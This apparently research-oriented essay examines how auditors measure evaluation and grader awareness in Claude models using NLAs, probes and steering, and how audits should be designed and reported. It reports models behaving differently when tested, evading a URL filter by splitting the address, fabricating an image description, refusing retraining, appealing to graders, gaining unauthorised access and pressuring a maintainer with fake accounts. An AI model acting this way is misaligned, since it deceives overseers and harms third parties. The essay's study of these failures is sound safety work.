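Evaluation awareness worries auditors because a model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test in its reasoning, but the NLA described the scenario as constructed.

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript for evaluation awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model did not mention a test in any transcript. For comparison, the same method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work.

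This 4% baseline is very uncertain, because two hits in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The counting rule also magnifies mistakes. If the NLA wrongly mentions a test in one description in 1,000, and the errors are independent, then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts will count as aware. At one mistake in 100, the figure is 39%. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have been describing the topic and not a belief that the conversation was itself a test.

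The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. Steering towards a representation of being tested raised the NLA measure, and steering away from it lowered it. This shows that the measure responds to that representation, but not that the representation is a belief. The researchers also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone with a sample in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several differences were within the noise. The rewriting also removed the exam format, so a tool that only recognised exam questions would show the same pattern. The results do support using the measure to compare evaluations, as the researchers recommend.

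For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three ways of measuring evaluation awareness:

- An NLA described 300 tokens from each transcript, and the score was the share of descriptions that referred to an evaluation. One mistaken description therefore has little effect.
- Three probes scored the same tokens. Anthropic made each probe by subtracting activations on one kind of prompt from activations on another, such as a prompt about a test and one about a conversation.
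- A follow-up question asked the model how likely the transcript was to be an evaluation.

All three measures showed high awareness in the automated behavioural audit, in which a Claude model plays out scenarios with the model under examination. They also gave higher scores to scenarios that another Claude model rated as more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another. They differed most on audits built from real coding sessions. The probes scored these about the same as genuine sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question scored them much higher. Whether the most realistic tests pass as real work therefore depends on which measure the auditor trusts.

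Anthropic suggests that the methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy or biased. Repeating each measurement on the same transcripts would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise. Another weakness is that the follow-up question prompts the model to reason about the whole transcript, so the model may conclude only then that it was in a test.

To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic weakened the three probe directions in the model's activations in 200 scenarios. It chose these scenarios partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them, so the effects may be larger than in the audit as a whole. Weakening the direction derived from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed reduced such remarks and increased misaligned behaviour. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

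The team also steered with five control directions, based on sentence pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The controls' effects on misaligned behaviour were comparable to or smaller than that of the observed-agent direction, so an increase in misaligned behaviour is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when combined with fewer remarks about tests, which the controls did not consistently produce. In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness may help the model act on concerns more than it helps the model notice them, though weakening the model's general caution could have the same effect.

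### What the published rates mean

Rates for different models are hard to compare because the definitions differ. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an internal analysis found that this model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. The summary also divides individual turns into five groups:

| Evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
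|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear from internals | 9.4% |
| In internals only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model openly mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the internal analysis clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. The two are connected, since they would coincide in only about 0.07% of turns if they were unrelated. But the internal analysis missed most of the awareness that the model stated openly. Similarly, in the blackmail test with Opus 4.6, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of open remarks. This is probably because 50 tokens from a long answer may not include the remark, and even tokens next to a remark did not lead to descriptions of a test.

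Later cards use a stricter definition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. An agent with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

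A judge who sees a description of a test next to a cautious decision may infer that the test led to the caution, but only an intervention could establish this. Measuring how often the method finds such a connection in ordinary user conversations would also help.

These rates make good audit results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on the behavioural audit. If awareness of a test influenced the model's choices in 32% of transcripts, some of that good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

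Outsiders can estimate this effect without access to activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

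In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) made a broader comparison, using models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when observed. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The line in peralice's experiment also partly revealed the purpose of the test, which may be why it worked.

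If this is right, a probe for "this is a test" may miss the model's belief about what the test is for, which matters most. In one transcript in the Mythos 5 card, the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, which a machine was about to dispense with no pharmacist on duty. The model recognised that this was a safety test, reasoned about what the "correct" behaviour would be, and decided to alert someone but not to intervene. If it had thought the test was about preventing harm, it might have tried to stop the machine.

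### A web address in pieces

The Mythos 5 card's summary states that the model knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. In one of the cases behind this claim, from the behavioural audit, the model needed figures from a public website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and the test environment blocked its first attempt. The model then wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. Its next command assembled the web address from fragments such as "ht" and "tps://" so that the filter would not recognise it. The NLA's output at these fragments described a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

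Any programmer would describe the command much as the NLA did. The verbaliser began as a copy of a language model that understands code, so its description may reflect only what the command does. The model might also represent the command this way when reading someone else's work. Anthropic does not report a comparison that would distinguish between these possibilities. One such comparison would put the same command in a transcript where the user had asked for a test of the filter. If the NLA still described a trick to get around the filter, the description would be little evidence that the model regarded its own action as forbidden.

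The card also doesn't report an intervention for this case, so it doesn't show that the representation influenced the command. But even without the NLA, the text is good evidence that the model knew it was evading the filter. The model had read the rule, its first attempt had failed, and there is hardly any innocent reason to split up "https://". The NLA supports this reading over the harmless explanation the model gave, but adds little to the evidence from the text.

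An internal reading can add more when the text is ambiguous. In another case, a user asked about an image that was missing from the conversation, and Mythos 5 described it in detail. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model was confused or making things up. The NLA's output repeatedly referred to fabrication. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how often the same NLA's output refers to fabrication when the model is describing a real image.

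A third case shows that a description can reflect the topic instead of the model's attitude. In a staged ritual about releasing the model from its safety training, Mythos 5 refused to consent to retraining but promised not to sabotage anything. At the same tokens, the NLA described the model as "weighing sabotage". The model had just written the word "sabotage", so its activations would presumably represent the idea whether or not the model was considering sabotage. Anthropic warns against reading these descriptions as the model's real position, because the conversation was about its autonomy and its objection to retraining.

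The same caution should apply to the claim about transgressive actions. The card's main text explains that NLA descriptions by themselves show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. The summary leaves out this qualification.

### Awareness of being graded

The evidence for grader awareness is much stronger. A model in training can raise its score by appealing to the language model that grades its work instead of doing the task better. Anthropic studied this in coding tasks, using another version of the model, not the final Mythos 5. It divided the training environments into two groups, one with a high risk of such exploitation and one with a low risk. For each transcript, an NLA described 50 random tokens, and a Claude-based grader judged whether the model was privately aware of being graded.

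The grader also classified the awareness as nominal if the model merely represented the existence of a grader, or exploitative if it considered how to appeal to one. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, the card reports hidden awareness in about 24% of training episodes in high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind in 6%. Exploitative awareness was almost entirely absent from low-risk environments.

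The comparison between environments may be biased because the Claude-based grader received a summary of the training environment before making its final decision. If the summary made it obvious that another model would judge the work, the grader may have been more likely to find awareness in that environment. Hiding the summary would have prevented this.

Anthropic also checked the result with probes, which did not use the grader's judgement. It built them from pairs of short prompts about an assistant writing code, where one prompt in each pair added that someone would grade the work. Within the high-risk environments, the probes were more active on transcripts that the NLA method had classified as aware. Both methods might still respond to the same words in a transcript, but they are unlikely to share the grader's bias. Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with SAEs, and suspects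 that the SAEs lack the relevant features or that its method for labelling features is inadequate.

Two comparisons serve as null models. In transcripts from real use inside the company, the NLA found little grader awareness, so it doesn't report grader awareness every time a model writes code. Awareness also increased during training in the high-risk environments. The tasks' subject matter can't easily explain this increase, but changes in the model's writing during training might. Running the early and late versions on the same transcripts and comparing their activations would remove that difference.

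Unlike the web address case, this one included an intervention. Anthropic weakened three directions associated with grading and measured three habits that graders seemed to encourage. The model often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. All three habits became less common. The model's reward also fell, and it fell most when Anthropic weakened the direction most specific to exploiting a grader. The researchers used weak steering that barely affected output quality, and included a control direction with no relevant meaning.

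This suggests that the representation influences how the model presents its work. It isn't the only cause, because rewriting the training prompts to resemble real use reduced the same habits while lowering measured awareness only modestly. The experiment also doesn't show that grader awareness makes the model more willing to cheat. Anthropic notes that steering the model towards this awareness and checking for more cheating would be a more direct test, but did not run it.

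In this case, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the internal readings did. Readers could have noticed the habits without access to activations, but the probes, the NLA and the steering together give a reason to attribute the habits partly to the grader.

### After an incident

Internal readings seem less suited to finding out how far a problem extends, which is the first task after an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

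The company found three of the cases by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts the search had missed, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Using an NLA for such a search would take far too much computation, because describing 50 activations from each of the 481 million transcripts would require about 12 trillion tokens of text.

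Auditors may also want to know what a model believed during an incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

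Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the exercise in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other developers' models.

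The model's answer to a direct question shows that it could recognise the harm, but not that it did so during the attack. The question may have prompted new reasoning, and follow-up questions about evaluation awareness have the same weakness. An internal reading taken during the attack avoids that problem, but a probe for "real people" might respond only to realistic names and addresses. An auditor could test this with simulated people whose details look equally realistic.

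Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes its targets as simulated. That way, the conclusion does not depend on what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic took a similar approach in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in security tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

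## How should an audit of a model's internals be designed and reported?

Several of Anthropic's readings were hard to interpret because there was nothing to compare them with. An auditor can plan comparisons before starting. Neuroscientists have worked out most of the comparisons an audit needs, but auditors have some tools and problems that neuroscientists don't.

### What is easier than in a brain

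*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs and return to the same units later. This makes some statistics used in brain research, such as cross-validated distances, unnecessary. An auditor also doesn't have to ask whether a few hundred recorded neurons represent a whole brain region. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar point about the many methods neuroscientists designed for small, noisy samples.

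An auditor who records all of a model's activations needs to correct for multiple tests even more than a neuroscientist does. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer produces 640,000 numbers for each token, about five times the number of voxels in a typical brain scan.

Interventions are also much easier in a network than in a brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) recommends treating the result of an analysis as a hypothesis and checking it with a further experiment. The best experiment is often infeasible in a brain but may take minutes in a network. Neuroscientists can also attribute a puzzling result to input from a region they didn't record. An auditor who has recorded every unit can rule out that explanation, so the analysis itself may be at fault.

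Finally, an auditor can copy the system, so a second team can repeat the audit on the identical model. The auditor can also turn copies into null models and into model organisms, which have a hidden behaviour planted in them. Someone other than the auditor should plant the behaviour because, as Lindsay warns, researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with leading them to it.

### What is harder

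An auditor of a single model has no group to compare it with, unlike a lab that scans 20 people. A result that looks alarming may be normal for models of that size. Running the same analysis on earlier versions of the model, or on open models, would give the auditor some idea of the normal range.

Auditors often have to show that something is absent, whereas neuroscientists mostly look for effects that are present and can leave a non-significant result unresolved. Auditors therefore need to know how likely their search was to find the thing if it existed.

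People in a scanner know they are in an experiment, so researchers often hide the hypothesis from them. A language model may also recognise a test and guess its purpose. New test scenarios don't solve this if the model recognises them as tests too, so the auditor also needs readings of the model's internals during real use.

A developer can train a model against a probe, or release the checkpoint on which the probe gives the best score. This problem has no real counterpart in neuroscience, where researchers don't train a brain to score well on RSA. If 20 checkpoints are equally deceptive and their scores vary by chance, the one chosen for its score will look unusually reassuring. Cross-validation during the audit can't correct this, because the developer has already chosen the checkpoint. The auditor should ask which measures influenced training or the choice of checkpoint, and use at least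 one that influenced neither.

### The claim, its rivals and the test cases

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside audits start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Those claims have to be specific enough to falsify, and "the model is honest" is too vague to test with a probe.

Take an invented example. A coding model sometimes reports that its tests passed when it has seen them fail, and an auditor has trained a probe that seems to detect this. The claim is that the model's activations represent its own report as false. The probe might instead respond to any claim of success, to failed tests, or to a false report anywhere in the text. The auditor needs cases for which these explanations predict different readings:

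| Case | Own report is false | Success claimed | Tests failed | False report in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail, model reports success | High | High | High | High |
| Tests fail, model reports failure | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Tests pass, model reports success | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Model exposes another agent's false report of success | Low | High | High | High |

A test set with only the top two rows could not distinguish the claim from two of the rival explanations. Adding honest reports of success tests whether the probe just detects claims of success. Only the bottom row tests whether the probe distinguishes the model's own false reports from someone else's. Other explanations will remain, such as a difference in tone, but the auditor can add a case to test each one that someone proposes.

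### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before looking at the test data, the auditor writes down which layer and tokens the probe will read, how it will be scored, how many times it will be trained, and which result would count against the claim. Auditors can't always plan this well at the start, so it makes sense to explore one set of transcripts freely, freeze the plan, and then apply it to another set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses.

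The number of training runs affects the best score an audit can report. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained each of their lie detectors 64 times, with different random starts and data splits. Their contour plots show the best of the 64 scores on the test set, because they wanted to know how well an auditor with given resources could do. In a real audit, this would be circular, because the same test set would be used both to choose the detector and to evaluate it. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 64 will typically be about 0.07 above the average.

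### Null models, a baseline and a ceiling

The auditor now tests the invented probe on 400 new transcripts. The model makes a false report in half of them, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The auditor also trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and trains a classifier on the text alone.

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on a random-weight copy | 0.74 |
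| Classifier reading only the text | 0.82 |
| Probe on the model | 0.86 |
| Ceiling from repeated labelling | 0.92 |

The probe's score of 0.86 is 0.36 above guessing. The random copy, which has none of what the model learned in training, already achieves two thirds of that gain (0.24). The probe beats the text classifier by only 0.04, and that classifier uses the failed tests and the claim of success, which a human reader can also see.

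The ceiling is estimated from people who label the same transcripts separately. Some reports are ambiguous ("the tests are mostly working"), so two raters agree on only about 85% of the transcripts. If their errors are independent, the ceiling is about 0.92. The text classifier therefore scored 0.10 below the ceiling, and using the internals closed 0.04 of that gap.

Even that 0.04 is uncertain. Suppose the probe and the text classifier both vary by 0.03 from one training run to another. With one run of each, the difference between them varies by

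√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042,

so the whole advantage could be luck. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce this to 0.013. The choice of transcripts adds further uncertainty, which extra training runs can't remove. If the probe alone is right on 32 of the 400 transcripts and the text classifier alone is right on 16, the difference has a standard error of about 0.017.

Those 16 transcripts also show why the auditor should measure how much the activations add to a classifier that already has the text, as well as comparing the two scores. A probe that only equalled the text classifier could still be useful if it made different mistakes, because a classifier that used both the text and the activations might beat either one alone.

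The text classifier used as a baseline should be strong, with the same labelled examples and the same information as the classifier that reads the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues found that access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC of lie detection by 0.13 on average across four open models. But their text-only detector received a compressed count of the tokens in the question and answer, which discards word order. They also acknowledge that the activations may have reflected the system prompt, which told the model whether to lie and was not given to the text-only detector. A language model reading the whole transcript would be a stronger baseline. When the auditor uses an agent, the baseline should be an agent that can ask the same number of questions but has no access to the internals, as Zhong and colleagues recommend.

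### Intervening and testing on other kinds of input

So far the invented audit has shown only that the information is readable. If the model uses it when writing the report, weakening the probe's direction should change how often the model misreports failed tests, but not the quality of the code or the reports of tests that passed. The auditor writes down these predictions before the test, then compares the effect with that of same-sized changes in random directions. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because another component may have compensated.

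The auditor then tests the probe on a kind of lie that was not in its training data, such as a false claim to have read a file. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On average, adding more transcripts of that same kind made the detectors that used hidden layers slightly worse on the other kinds. An auditor with money for more transcripts should therefore probably spend it on new kinds of lie.

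If the hypothetical probe fails on claims about files, it may still be useful for monitoring test reports, as long as the auditor limits the conclusion to test reports.

### Writing the report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them instead of picking one. A report on the invented audit, before any intervention, might read:

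"The probe identified false reports in new transcripts about software tests with 0.86 accuracy, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that used only the text. This difference is close to the variation between training runs. We have not shown that the model uses the information, or that the probe detects other kinds of false report."

An audit report should state a specific finding that readers can use, rather than a broad claim such as "we found the model's lie detector". It should also list the analyses that failed, the layers and probes the auditor tried while exploring, and any access the developer refused.

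### How many cases does a claim of absence need?

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This assumes that the auditor would recognise every instance. If the tool catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s·n).

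| Rate to rule out | Cases needed if the tool catches everything | Cases needed if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to software and finds that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. Giving no harmful answers to any of them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.58%, or 5,800 harmful answers a day for a model that receives a million such requests daily.

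Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result can change one's beliefs about rare harms. If the rate of harm is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so the odds hardly move. A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide far more evidence. If an expert team can elicit the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt by that team is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts. A team that succeeds with 90% of both would provide no evidence, despite its high success rate.

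Looking inside a model can reveal a hidden goal in far fewer conversations than watching its behaviour. A goal might affect behaviour in one conversation in a million but be active in one in a hundred, and a tool that reliably detects it when active would then need only a few hundred conversations. It is hard to establish that a tool is this reliable. An auditor can estimate its detection rate on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal), but the rate may be lower for a goal that arose in ordinary training.

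The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred cases made by paraphrasing 30 scenarios ten times each may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, which would put the bound near 10% instead of 1%. Running each prompt only once can also miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small model sometimes gave unsafe answers to prompts it had handled safely on other runs.

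Independence between test cases fails most seriously when the model recognises the test. If it then decides to behave well throughout, 3,000 clean cases all reflect that one decision. Kaur points out that, however many cases the auditor adds, together they can't provide more evidence than that decision does.

A clean record must also be relevant to how people will use the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each stage. The auditor wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record justifies that confidence for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success in deployment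 is never more likely than in testing, whatever has happened before, and the auditor can't check this from the test itself.

Some claims of absence don't require sampling. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers should be able to claim that a model never tried to subvert its oversight during internal use. If the company has kept every transcript, a monitor can search them all, and the result depends only on the monitor's accuracy. But a single attempt would make the claim false, and a monitor that catches 90% of attempts has a one in ten chance of missing it.

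### What access do outside auditors need?

The text classifier and the ceiling require only transcripts and labels, while probes require activations. Interventions and random-weight copies require permission to run altered versions of the model, and planting a behaviour requires permission to train one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

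Access to more of a model's internals doesn't always improve an audit much. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries and a larger probe helped more than access to hidden layers. An auditor negotiating for access might therefore ask for one layer and a lot of varied data instead of the whole model. However, these results come from specific tasks and one kind of detector, and an auditor who doesn't yet know where to look may need more access.

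A developer could also run the auditor's code and return only the results. That protects trade secrets, but the auditor has to trust them. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who swaps in the model's response to a different input. For small classifiers, a detector given only the final yes-or-no answers could not identify the swap, while one also given the hidden layers did better than chance.

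Outsiders have faced severe limits even after serious incidents. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

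In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's part is the longest of those with a published length, with six people working inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire will analyse model internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

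Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement in which Transluce staff can read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one internal model, and many transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. But Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

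An auditor's report of finding nothing means little unless readers know what the auditor could examine. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for openness about methods, findings and access. It also calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. This would suit models that change during training better than a single visit would.

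### What the controls cost

Most controls for a probe take little compute, because the auditor stores the activations once and reuses them for every training run and every shuffle of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05. If the invented audit used 2,000 transcripts in all, 20 copies of the model with random weights would have to process 40,000 transcripts but generate none.

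Labellers' time may cost more. If labelling a transcript takes ten minutes, a second rater needs about 67 hours to label the 400 test transcripts. The auditor can reduce this time by having the second rater label only a random sample, but the estimate of the ceiling will be less certain.

Testing a tool against null models takes much longer when the tool itself is slow to train. An NLA like the one for Gemma-3-27B takes a day and a half to train, so training one for each of 20 null models would take a month. An auditor might reasonably use only one or two well-chosen controls, such as the checkpoint from before a suspicious round of training, and report how many there were. Two controls can't support a p-value below 0.05, but they can still show whether the tool gives the same alarming descriptions of a model that lacks the suspected goal.
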